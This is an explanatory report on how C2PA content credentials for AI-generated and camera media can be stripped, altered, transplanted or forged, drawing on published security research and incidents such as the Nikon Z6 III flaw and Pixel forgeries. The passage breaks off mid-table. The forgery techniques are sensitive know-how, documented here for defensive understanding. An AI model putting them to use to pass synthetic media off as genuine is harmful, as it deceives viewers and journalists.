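# Forging and Tampering with C2PA Content Credentials on Synthetic Media

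## What a content credential records and what its signature proves

A content credential is a signed record attached to an image, video or audio file. It describes the file's provenance, meaning which camera or AI model produced it, when, and what edits followed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the technical specification for these records, which is also called C2PA. The scheme is meant to let someone who comes across a startling picture check its history, now that AI-generated images have become too realistic to detect by eye.

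C2PA drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, a joint effort of the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft founded the coalition in February 2021 with Arm, Intel and the image-verification firm Truepic, according to AgentWiki. It now operates under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open technical projects. C2PA (2025) counted over 300 participating organisations, institutions and individuals.

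Credentials are optional, but a growing range of products attaches them. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its photographs. Sony's compatible cameras sign still images at capture, but not yet video, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* (Stout, December 2026) reports that Sony has opened its proof-of-capture service to individual photographers. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone has passed the C2PA coalition's conformance program, which certifies products, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of C2PA. Adobe builds credentials into Creative Cloud, and AI image generators attach them to their output. In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an opt-in iPhone camera mode with a signing scheme separate from C2PA (Apple,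 2026).

### How a generator signs an image

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a flooded street and gets back a six-pixel greyscale picture in a twelve-byte file. The user tags the picture with a latitude and longitude. Real files are much larger (the manifest alone takes up kilobytes), but the steps are the same.

| Bytes | Contents | Values | Covered by the hash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Width and height | 3, 2 | Yes |
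| 3–4 | Location | 52, 13 | No: exclusion range |
| 5–6 | The manifest | Written last | No: exclusion range |
| 7–12 | Six pixels | 200, 198, 60, 61, 90, 205 | Yes |

The generator first writes assertions, each a single statement about the file. An ordinary manifest must contain at least two, the first of which records actions. For the flooded street, the action is "created". Following C2PA's guidance for implementers, the generator also adds a source type, "trained algorithmic media", which marks the picture as the output of an AI model. A camera would record the same action with a different source type. Much of the trouble with forged credentials depends on who can get the source type signed, and with whose key.

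The second compulsory assertion is the hard binding, which uses a hash to tie the manifest to a particular file. A hash is a short number computed from a long string of bytes in such a way that a different string will in practice give a different number. The generator cannot hash the whole file, because the manifest sits inside the file and contains the hash, so writing the hash would change the bytes being hashed. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, therefore specifies an exclusion range. The generator marks off the bytes where the manifest will go and hashes the rest.

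Since version 2.2 (May 2025), C2PA has let generators exclude ordinary metadata from the hash as well as the manifest. This metadata is the information on place, time and equipment that image files commonly carry outside the manifest. The generator in the example excluded the location so that the user can delete it later without breaking the credential. Version 2.3 advises generators to include such metadata in the hash where possible, but does not require them to.

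Real generators use SHA-256 or a longer hash from the same family. This example uses a simplified hash that multiplies each covered byte by its position in the file, adds up the products, and keeps the last three digits. The products for the eight covered bytes add up to 7,591, so the hash is 591. The generator writes 591 into the hard binding and records which bytes it skipped.

Next, the generator writes the claim, which lists every assertion and its hash. The claim separates the assertions that the signer vouches for from those it merely passes on, such as text that a person typed in. The generator then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. That key is included with the signature in a signing certificate, a document that links the key to a company, product or device. The assertions,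 claim and signature together make up the manifest.

The generator may also ask an outside service for a trusted timestamp. It sends the service a hash of the signature, and the service returns a signed statement that the signature existed at that moment. This shows that the signing happened no later than then, but not how old the picture already was. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid once the signing certificate expires.

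A manifest can also be linked to its picture by a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark in the image or a fingerprint that software computes from how the image looks. A soft binding helps people find a copy of the manifest in an online repository when the original is no longer attached to the file. Because a fingerprint also matches near-copies, C2PA forbids using it in place of the hard binding.

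### How a validator checks it

Suppose a newspaper's picture editor opens the picture in a validator, the software that checks manifests and displays the result. The validator hashes the file again, skipping the bytes that the manifest excludes, and gets 591, which matches the hard binding. The validator then hashes each assertion, compares the results with the hashes in the claim, and uses the public key in the certificate to check the claim's signature.

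Suppose someone brightens a single pixel by the smallest possible step, changing byte 9 from 60 to 61. The sum rises by nine and the hash becomes 600. The validator finds 591 in the hard binding and reports a mismatch. If the tamperer changes the hard binding to 600, it no longer matches the hash of it stored in the claim. Changing the claim as well would break the signature, and making a new signature that passes under the same certificate requires the private key.

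Under the toy rule, changes to a file can cancel out. Raising byte 8 by three and lowering byte 12 by two alters the picture but leaves the hash at 591. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values and no known shortcut of this kind, so nobody expects to find a second file that matches an existing manifest.

The hash does not cover the location, so changing bytes 3 and 4 from 52 and 13 to 48 and 2 moves the flooded street from Berlin to Paris while the hash stays at 591. C2PA's explainer for general readers compares file and manifest to two puzzle pieces that stop fitting after any alteration, "however insignificant". That is true of the pixels but not of anything a generator has chosen to exclude from the hash. Under the specification, extra exclusions call for only an informational note, so the validator does not report a failure.

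So far the validator has established that whoever holds the private key signed this claim about this file, but not who that is. Anyone can create a pair of keys and issue a certificate with a famous company's name on it. The validator therefore follows the certificate back to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on a trust list. Web browsers check a site's identity in much the same way. C2PA introduced an official trust list with version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024, and its conformance program now manages the list. Validators must include it, but their makers may add other issuers, and C2PA recommends that they let users add issuers too.

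The specification grades a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the format. It is valid if the signature also checks out, the certificate was in date, and the validator has not found that the issuer revoked the certificate. It is trusted only if the issuer is also on the trust list. "Valid" is easy to misread, because a manifest from an unknown signer can be valid.

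A failed check does not prove tampering, because social media platforms routinely resize and recompress uploads, which also changes the bytes. Many platforms remove the manifest altogether, so an authentic photograph can arrive with no credential, and the validator then has nothing to report for or against its authenticity.

### Intact, accurate, true

A valid signature on a picture proves that the parts of the record covered by the signature and the hash are intact. It does not prove that the statements in the record are accurate or that the picture shows what happened.

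A credential can be unchanged since signing and still be false. If the maker of an image generator configures it to label everything it produces as a camera capture, the hashes will match and the signature will verify. No check on the file would expose the false label, because it was there before the signing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly states that verification can show that a protected assertion has not changed since signing, but cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. C2PA's trust model covers only the identity of the signer, and leaves viewers to decide, knowing who signed, whether to believe the assertions.

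Sometimes nobody has vouched for a statement that the hash protects. If the generator had included the location in the hashed data, the validator would detect any later change to it, but the location could still have been wrong from the start. Under the specification, the signer is responsible for the location being correct only if the signer copies it into an assertion.

The second and third questions have different answers when someone displays the flooded street on a good monitor and photographs the monitor with a signing camera. The record is intact and correctly states that a camera captured the image, but no street flooded. Sony offers a depth check meant to tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection to Apple's scheme within days of its announcement. A depth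 check can help detect a photographed screen, but not a staged scene or a real flood captioned with the wrong year.

The word "authenticity" adds to the confusion because it is used in two senses. In C2PA's glossary, it is a property of facts that a validator can verify "as not having been tampered with", which is the first question. Golaszewski and colleagues use it for whether content truthfully represents real events, which is the third. C2PA's explainer describes a badge that shows users that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". A newspaper reader who sees such a badge next to a photograph will probably think it means the photograph truthfully represents real events, but C2PA's own documents state that provenance alone cannot establish that.

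### Five security goals

Even the narrow question of whether a record is intact must be broken down before anyone can test a system against it. Golaszewski and colleagues divide it into five goals. They find only the first two among C2PA's own security claims and argue that any trustworthy provenance system also needs the other three.

| Goal | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity (C2PA's own) | Conforming validators detect tampering with the content credential | Relabelling the AI image as a camera capture makes the check fail |
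| Weak file integrity (C2PA's own) | Conforming validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | Changing a pixel from 60 to 61 makes the check fail |
| Timestamp agreement (added) | The generator and the validator agree on the timestamp | The editor sees the time that the generator obtained for its signature |
| Validator consistency (added) | Conforming validators with the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid | A second validator gives the editor the same verdict |
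| Strong file integrity (added) | Conforming validators detect a change to any bit of the file, ordinary metadata included | Moving the street from Berlin to Paris makes the check fail |

The fourth goal's proviso about trust lists matters because two validators that recognise different issuers can reach different results even when both work correctly. The fifth goal is the most contestable of the added three. C2PA permits exclusions partly for privacy, so that a photographer can remove a location later, and a system with strong file integrity has to offer another way to do that. Golaszewski and colleagues propose using additional signatures. They conclude that the current C2PA specifications and the products built on them meet none of the five goals.

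### Ways of defeating a credential

Stripping means removing the manifest from a file, on purpose or as a side effect of uploading or re-encoding, and C2PA offers no protection against it. Altering means changing part of a signed file or its manifest while leaving the credential in place, as with the coordinates in the example. Transplanting means moving a manifest or a watermark from one file to another. Re-signing means attaching a new manifest, signed with a different certificate, to a file whose original manifest has been removed. Forging means producing a manifest that makes false statements about a file but still passes validation.

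## Removing, altering and transplanting credentials

Suppose someone has the signed twelve-byte picture of the flooded street but not the generator's private key, and tries the four changes below. The last row uses a real photograph with the same dimensions and location, whose pixels are 120, 131, 140, 88, 92 and 75.

| Change | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file | Validator's report |
|---|---|---|---|
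| Delete the manifest (bytes 5–6) | None | Nothing to compare | No credential |
| Swap width and height (bytes 1–2) | 591 | 592 | Mismatch |
| Move the location from Berlin to Paris (bytes 3–4) | 591 | 591 | No failure |
| Copy the manifest into the real photograph | 591 | 947 | Mismatch |

The hard binding prevents a manifest copied from an AI-generated image from validating on a genuine photograph, which would otherwise carry a signed statement that an AI model made it. A false location can pass validation when the generator leaves those bytes out of the hash. Deleting the manifest triggers no validation error because the hash is deleted with it.

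### Stripping

In its security document, C2PA concedes a lack of protection only against the removal of a whole manifest, which also removes the claim's list of assertions. If someone removes only the assertion that labels the file as "trained algorithmic media", the list remains and the validator finds that an assertion is missing.

A validator that treated a missing manifest as suspicious would flag almost every image online, so an AI-generated image whose manifest has been removed does not stand out. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the standards body for press metadata, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%.

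Credentials can also be lost without an attacker. In October 2025, reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its credential included "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted it to eight social media platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), none of the platforms kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that users had to click to read. A test of one clip from one generator cannot give a failure rate for AI video in general, but losing the credential on all eight platforms is unlikely to be chance. The owners of YouTube, Facebook and LinkedIn all sit on C2PA's steering committee.

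A platform can also read a credential at upload, label the post and then discard the credential, so tests of labelling don't measure whether credentials survive. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. In a later test on the same five platforms, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

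Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made the content, the device that uploaded it and the platform. IPTC dates the later test to March 2026 and gives the example of Pinterest, which picked up the C2PA metadata in OpenAI's images but not in Google's, although both companies state the source type in a manifest.

### Altering the time

Golaszewski and colleagues also looked for changes that leave a credential in place and still passing validation. The team is from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, selected validators and version 0.1 of the conformance program. They also took pictures with a Google Pixel 10, which C2PA listed at its highest assurance level, and ran example files through several public validators.

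The team then carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers build a mathematical model of the messages each party sends. They assume an attacker who can intercept and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography, and use software to work out what could happen. The team found that a generator and a validator are guaranteed to agree on the assertions in a claim, but not on its trusted timestamp.

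In a February 2026 talk abstract, Golaszewski and colleagues still said that C2PA made assertions tamper-evident. By April they had concluded that it failed at this goal too, because validators don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. The two conclusions are consistent if the first assumes an attacker without a signing key and the second assumes one with a compromised key.

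The timestamp weakness arises because the generator signs the claim before the timestamp exists, so the signature cannot cover the timestamp. C2PA (2025) therefore has generators store the timestamping service's reply in a header that the signature does not protect. The timestamp refers to the signature, the signature to the claim, and the claim, through the hard binding, to the pixels. Because nothing refers back to the timestamp, someone can replace it with a newer one for the same signature and every check still succeeds. The new timestamp is also accurate, since the signature did exist at the later time.

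An honest timestamping service certifies only the current time, so this attack can make a recording look newer but not older. The new time must also fall before the signing certificate expires, or the validator rejects the claim. The attack can still reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a mayor says in a video recorded on Monday that a dam is safe, and the dam fails on Tuesday. A copy of the video with a timestamp from Wednesday makes the mayor appear to deny a disaster that had already happened. C2PA describes this kind of attack in its list of threats.

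In a demonstration, Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on an image. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original.

Deleting the timestamp from an old but authentic photograph can also make its credential fail validation if the signing certificate has expired. Credentials can lapse without any attack, too. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

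The proposed repair is to put timestamped evidence of when the content was created or signed into an assertion. The claim would list that evidence and the signature would cover it, so replacing it would break the credential. The specification already lets a signer record a claimed signing time under the signature's protection, but this is only the signer's word. A validator may check that the claimed time is no later than the trusted timestamp, but a timestamp that someone has changed to a later time passes that check. For signers who need to preserve the time, C2PA suggests adding another signature that includes the original timestamp, or uploading a copy to a place that records the date.

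### Altering the place

The Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's GPS location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues took a picture with the phone and changed the recorded location. ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. Attackers could use the same weakness to make a genuine photograph of a flood or a bombing appear to have been taken in another country. The credential would still correctly say that a Pixel camera took the picture, which might make the false location more convincing.

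The exclusion allows more than privacy requires, because a photographer needs to be able to delete a location but not to replace it undetected. C2PA already allows deletion without undetected replacement for data inside a manifest. When someone builds on an earlier file, the new signer can redact an assertion from the earlier manifest, and the new claim must record the removal. Nobody can modify the assertion and keep the credential intact. The additional signatures that Golaszewski and colleagues propose would handle redactions of locations and other ordinary metadata in a similar way, and the hash would cover the entire file.

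They report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They had complained that manifests did not include the version of the specification they followed. Version 2.3 added an optional field for this, which validators may ignore. Version 2.4 still allows generators to exclude ordinary metadata from the hash and still stores the timestamp outside the signature's protection.

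### Recovering a manifest, and transplanting a watermark

C2PA uses soft bindings to recover credentials that have been stripped from a file. A whole manifest is too large to hide easily in an image, but a watermark can carry a short identifier that points to a stored copy.

Suppose the generator hides such a number in the flooded-street picture by making some pixel values odd and others even. If even means 0 and odd means 1, the pixel values 200, 198, 60, 61, 90 and 205 give 000101, which is binary for 5. The generator files a copy of the manifest under number 5 in an online repository. If the picture later turns up without its manifest, a validator can read the 5 and fetch the copy. Real watermarks spread the number across the image in a way meant to survive recompression and cropping.

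Using a soft binding to recover removed credentials works only if the generator added one and someone stored the manifest. In a passage on trust and privacy, C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* cites guidance that generators should offer soft bindings as an opt-in addition.

A reference number can also end up on the wrong picture. The real photograph's pixels encode 010001, or 17. Changing 131 to 130 and 88 to 89 makes them encode 5, and no viewer would see the difference. A validator that relied on the watermark alone would fetch the flooded street's manifest and present the photograph as AI-generated. Similarly, an AI-generated image could carry a genuine photograph's number and be presented with that photograph's history. Real watermarks are much harder to forge than this one, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026)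 cites practical removal and transplantation attacks on open-source watermarking tools.

Fingerprints have a similar weakness, because an attacker may be able to construct a file whose fingerprint matches another file's. C2PA lists attacks that use such matches to give malicious media a legitimate manifest or legitimate media a malicious one. To give legitimate media a malicious manifest, the attacker also has to get that manifest into a repository that the validator searches.

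The fetched manifest also contains a hard binding, which a validator can check against the image's hash. The altered photograph's hash is 949 and the manifest records 591, so this check detects the transplant. But suppose a platform recompresses the genuine photograph of the flooded street and changes a pixel from 60 to 62. The watermark still decodes to 5, as intended, but the hash becomes 609 and the check fails. A validator therefore can't use the hash mismatch to distinguish the recompressed copy from the transplant.

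In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) considered 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 give high confidence in a file's provenance. In those 20, either the file's own manifest validates or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that validates. Both routes require an exact hash match, so recovering a stored manifest gives the strongest result when someone has removed the original manifest and left the rest of the file unchanged. For the recompressed copies that circulate on social media, a surviving watermark can supply a lead but not a high-confidence answer.

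Young and colleagues exclude fingerprints from high-confidence results and reserve them for manual forensic work. They recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results, with weaker signals available to forensic investigators. This would prevent some false accusations, but ordinary users would get no information about many of the files they see.

The study also warns against opening watermark detectors to the public without further safeguards. Someone with unlimited access to a detector can keep adjusting an image until the detector gives the result they want, which security researchers call an oracle attack. The study suggests using several watermarks or unique keys as a defence.

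### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file's watermark and manifest can contradict each other even when each passes its own check. Nemecek and colleagues deliberately produced such files. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, added a 256-bit watermark with Meta's Pixel Seal, and signed the same watermarked images with two different manifests. One manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image. The other, misleading manifest recorded only an edit in a photo editor and omitted the source type.

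All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the cryptographic checks, although their watermarks still marked them as AI-generated. When the researchers uploaded one image to the Verify tool with each manifest in turn, the tool labelled it first as AI-generated and then as edited by a human. The tool does not check for watermarks. It warned only that the certificate's issuer was unknown, as the researchers had made the certificate themselves. In C2PA's terms the manifests were valid but not trusted, so the experiment does not show that a signer on the trust list would have produced them. Nemecek and colleagues argue that an ordinary editing program with a recognised certificate could produce the same contradiction without the warning, because the specification does not require the program to check for watermarks before signing.

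The two manifests differ in the recorded action and the software name, as well as in the single omitted field that the paper describes as the difference. The misleading template printed in the paper lists only an "edited" action, whereas version 2.3 of the C2PA specification also requires a "created" or "opened" action. A stricter validator might have rejected that template, but an editing program that opened an unlabelled image and recorded both steps would leave the same gap.

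The proposed remedy is to check both signals and compare them. The researchers tested this on 3,500 files: 500 images with neither signal, 500 with only a watermark, 500 with the honest manifest, 500 with the misleading one, and 1,500 with the misleading manifest whose images had been degraded by JPEG compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least 75% of the 256 bits. Unmarked images averaged 50%, the rate expected by chance, and no watermarked image fell below 90%, even when degraded. The combined check classified all 3,500 files correctly.

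The perfect score mostly reflects how well the Pixel Seal watermark survived the damage. The classification follows from a fixed rule once the detector reads the watermark correctly, and the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection. The damage could erase a weaker watermark, which would be the only evidence against the misleading manifest, and the combined check would then miss the file.

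The test set also contained no real photographs. If someone transplanted an AI watermark onto a real photograph and then saved it from an editing program that signs its output, the file would show the same contradiction as the AI-generated images, and the combined check would classify it as fake.

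## Forging credentials that pass as valid

Suppose someone wants the AI-generated image of a flooded street to pass as a photograph. Editing its manifest would invalidate the signature, so the forger discards the manifest and tries one of the methods in the table below. The camera's and phone's certificates are assumed to come from issuers on the trust list.

| Forgery | What the forger must defeat | Validator's report |
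|---|---|---|
| Paste C2PA's badge into the picture | The viewer's judgement | No credential |
| Sign with a homemade certificate | Users who do not check the issuer | Valid, not trusted |
| Get a signing camera to treat the picture as its own | The camera's checks on its input | Trusted |
| Take over a phone and have its key sign the picture | The phone's operating system | Trusted |

### Pasted badges and self-issued certificates

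C2PA's badge is meaningful only when a website or app displays it after running a validator. Pasting a badge into the corner of an image changes only the pixels. Anyone who checks the file will find no credential, but many viewers never check.

Someone can use the same trick to discredit a genuine photograph by pasting an "AI-generated" mark onto it. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for anything that makes authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. They expect attacks on visible marks to be inevitable, and advise regulators to support a single standard design if they require such marks.

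Signing with a self-issued certificate brings a forgery closer to passing as valid, because the file then contains a real manifest with a signature that verifies. In his 2024 talk *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, Neal Krawetz, who runs Hacker Factor and later worked on the Golaszewski study, promised a live demonstration of a C2PA forgery made in under a minute. He acknowledged in his slides that an examiner could show that the signature was untrusted, but he worried that regular users would "blindly trust C2PA" without looking.

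*C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, a post on Krawetz's blog, describes using a homemade root certificate, the one at the top of a chain, to issue signing certificates in any company's name. It adds that Truepic, a founder of C2PA, had also created its own root. Validators can't distinguish Truepic's root from a forger's mathematically, so they need the trust list.

C2PA acknowledges that its trust list remained internal and unofficial until the conformance program took it over. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed* dates the launch to mid-2025 and counts 26 certificates on the list in July 2026. Krawetz's demonstration therefore predates the official list. When Goedecke checked one of Krawetz's forged images in 2026, the validator reported that the image was signed but that the root was not trusted.

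The trust list defeats this forgery as long as the validator makes the warning clear and the user heeds it. To avoid the warning, a forger needs a signature from a key that a listed issuer has certified. Cameras and phones that anyone can buy contain such keys.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6 III camera on 27 August, with an "Authenticity Service" that it said would increase the credibility of images. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw in the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

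The Z6 III can blend two exposures into one image, and one of the two can be an existing file. The camera did not check whether that file came from a camera with signing switched on. Horshack used a second Z6 III, which had no signing certificate, to photograph the words "Hacked by Horshack!", then blended that picture with a black frame on the signing camera. A black frame's pixels are all 0, so adding one to the flooded street would leave its values at 200, 198, 60, 61, 90 and 205. The camera signed the result as its own photo, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool accepted it.

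Horshack exploited a flaw in what the camera would sign. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that this did not require breaking the cryptography. The key stayed in the camera, and the signature was genuine.

PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned files as input, and Horshack suggested that it not sign blended images at all. C2PA's format offers another option, because a manifest can list the earlier files that went into a new one, called ingredients, along with the result of validating each. If the Z6 III had listed the borrowed exposure as an ingredient without a credential, viewers could have seen that part of the picture had no known origin.

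The first forgery was still a photograph of a graphic. Horshack then got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image, a pug flying a passenger jet, by presenting it as a Nikon raw file. Unlike a photograph of a monitor, such a copy has no glare or screen pattern to give it away. The pug came out in two purplish tones. Horshack attributed this to a rudimentary colour conversion that he had not had time to improve, in an account printed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

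Nikon had suspended the service by 5 September, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that these cameras lost their certificates only when their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

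Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued before the suspension. Photographers who had used the service legitimately also lost their proof of provenance. According to heise's commentary *Photo news*, the flaw had probably led to few fake photographs because so few people used the system.

### The Pixel Camera app

Google's Pixel phones are a harder target. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how the phone creates each signing key inside a security chip built to resist extraction. Before Google issues a certificate for the key, its servers require an attestation, a report signed by the phone's hardware. The report shows that the phone is genuine and started up with approved software, how recently it received security updates, and which app is requesting the certificate.

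On the Pixel 10, this design earned the Pixel Camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest rating C2PA had defined. An assurance level indicates how well a product protects its signing key, the media and assertions it handles, and the software environment where it creates manifests. The issuer records the level in the signing certificate, so a validator can tell whether a file came from a well-protected product or a weaker one.

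In January 2026, Young and colleagues judged secure signing to be "relatively tractable" on phones. They reasoned that Android and iOS can detect when an owner has taken control of the operating system, and can report whether the expected app is running unmodified. They cited Lynch and Hanna's post as an example.

Seven months later, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture with a credential that presented it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. Buchanan also posted a forged video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera".

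The forgeries did not require extracting a key. The security chip keeps the key secret but cannot verify that the data it receives came from the camera's sensor. It relies on the operating system to let only the camera app use the key, so an attacker who controls the operating system can impersonate the app and have the chip sign any file.

Owners who replace a phone's software in the ordinary way must first unlock the phone, and the attestation shows that it is unlocked. An attacker who takes control through a security flaw leaves the lock and the approved software unchanged. The attestation then looks the same as one from an uncompromised phone, so Google's servers issue the certificate.

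Lynch and Hanna acknowledged that the security of any claim depends on the app and operating system being intact and up to date. Buchanan objects that attackers can use some flaws before a fix arrives, and that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile others. Some flaws are in the hardware, and Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android "cannot be realistically patched". Buchanan's own tests cast some doubt on this conclusion, since one hardware attack stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update, although it still worked on Pixels.

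The two Pixels Buchanan mentions testing, the 8a and 9a, are also older than the Pixel 10, for which Google announced the rating. The Pixel 10 may be harder to take over, but if an attacker did so after startup, its chip would have the same difficulty distinguishing a real photograph from a substitute.

Buchanan says the companies concerned had at least 90 days' notice. The only response from Google that the post records came on the day of publication, when the label disappeared from the YouTube video, apparently because someone removed it by hand. Buchanan then linked to another forged video instead. Removing individual labels leaves the phones able to produce more forgeries.

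Young and colleagues had themselves described the underlying weakness, writing that most platforms can stop someone from extracting a key but have "very limited" protections against an unauthorised program using it. They considered phones better protected than PCs in this respect, but Buchanan's forgeries show that this advantage disappears once an attacker controls the phone's operating system.

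### Signing on a device and signing in the cloud

An online image generator can avoid much of this trouble because it creates the picture and signs the manifest on its own servers, where users have no access to the signing software or the key. The company's own administrators are the main people who could misuse the key. Young and colleagues therefore consider cloud signing more secure than signing on a user's device.

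PCs are especially hard to secure because owners with administrator rights can modify almost any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Young and colleagues expect signing on such devices to produce misleading credentials, including genuine media marked as synthetic, and fear this would also damage the reputation of credentials signed in the cloud. They say conventional offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence provenance either, and call for secure enclaves, which are areas of hardware that the rest of the device cannot tamper with.

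A cloud service can reliably record that it generated an image, but it cannot observe a photograph being taken. The first claim that a camera captured a scene has to come from a device at the scene, and the person who would benefit from a forgery usually controls that device.

Apple's Reference Image, which is separate from C2PA, splits signing between the camera sensor and Apple's servers. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the sensor signs the raw image data with its own key before the data leave the sensor. If the user later asks for a viewable version, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature, process the image and sign the result. Gregory, who helped develop C2PA's guiding principles and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, considers this the most reliable capture method so far.

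Taking over the operating system was enough to substitute another picture on the Pixel, but it should not be enough with Apple's design, because the sensor signs first. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan expected that a design of this kind might leave photographing a screen as the easiest attack. Gregory notes that Apple's white paper does not specify whether its fraud checks test for photographed screens.

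### Why forgeries outlive their discovery

Once a company learns that someone has misused a key, it can revoke the certificate. This works only if validators check for revocation, which C2PA does not require. PetaPixel reported in September 2025 that the available validation tools did not check by default and so still accepted Horshack's forged images. When users forced a check, the images failed validation. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one validation tool to turn the check on by default.

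Golaszewski and colleagues found that conforming validators produce inconsistent results and accept manifests signed with certificates known to be compromised. They blame C2PA's revocation policies for the second problem and conclude that it violates all five of their security goals. Someone with a compromised key can alter a file in any way and then sign a new manifest for it.

One reason to leave the check optional is privacy. The usual method is to ask the issuer about a particular certificate, which reveals to the issuer that someone at a certain internet address is examining a file signed with it. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that issuers can always recognise the certificates they issued. One of its examples is a whistleblower who signs recordings with a corporate identity and does not want the employer to trace them. The risk is greater on a Pixel, where each photograph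 has its own certificate, so asking about a certificate is in effect asking about a single photograph.

A validator can avoid revealing which certificate it is checking by downloading the issuer's whole list of revoked certificates and searching it locally. C2PA instead recommends that the signing program request the certificate's status from the issuer and store the response in the manifest, so that viewers don't have to contact the issuer. But the stored response shows only that the issuer had not revoked the certificate at the time of the request. If Horshack had stored such a response with a forgery on 1 September 2025, it would have shown a certificate in good standing, because Nikon did not confirm the flaw until 4 September. A validator can catch a forgery made before anyone discovered the problem only by checking the certificate's status later.

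Even when validators do check, the company has to decide how much to revoke. Nikon revoked every certificate its service had issued, including the legitimate ones. According to Gregory, Apple can revoke all the images from one sensor, for instance if they differ too much from what its sensors should physically produce. Google has made this kind of targeting difficult. Lynch and Hanna write that not even Google can use the credentials to link one Pixel photograph to another. If so, Google can revoke the certificate on a reported forgery, but it cannot use the certificates to find other forgeries from the same phone.

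A forgery can also remain valid after its signing certificate expires. Suppose a certificate lasts a year and a forger obtains a trusted timestamp in the third month. The timestamping service receives only a hash, so it cannot detect that the picture is fake. Five years later, a validator can still confirm that the signature dates from before the certificate expired, so the forgery passes. C2PA designed timestamps to keep credentials valid beyond the life of a certificate, and this applies to forged credentials too. According to an older edition of C2PA's security document, manifests can be validated indefinitely, even if the signing certificate later expires or the issuer revokes it.

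### What certification does not examine

The conformance program is supposed to keep weak products from obtaining trusted certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 of the program certified products "without technical review or defined requirements". In September 2025, C2PA described a stricter process. Companies sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products conform, and each assurance level has written security requirements. The issuer also considers the product's design and current security state before issuing a certificate.

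The requirements may have improved since version 0.1, but a company's evidence about its own product still cannot replace an independent attempt to break it. Buchanan's forgeries showed that a check at the time of issue can also miss a phone that someone has already taken over. Young and colleagues say that certificates must reflect a product's actual security, and that trust list maintainers should update their lists after incidents.

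The heise commentary proposes that companies in the Content Authenticity Initiative test each other's firmware before release, even if this delays new cameras. Horshack found the Nikon flaw by trying an ordinary menu feature with a file from another camera, a test that a rival manufacturer's engineers could have run before the firmware was released.

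## Whether provenance can defend against deepfakes

A credential could help against deepfakes by recording that an AI model made a fake, or by letting an honest source prove that a picture is its own. The table shows whether each use works for three files. People can download the open model in the first row and run it on their own computers without any signing software.

| File | Does a credential expose a fake? | Does it help an honest source? |
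|---|---|---|
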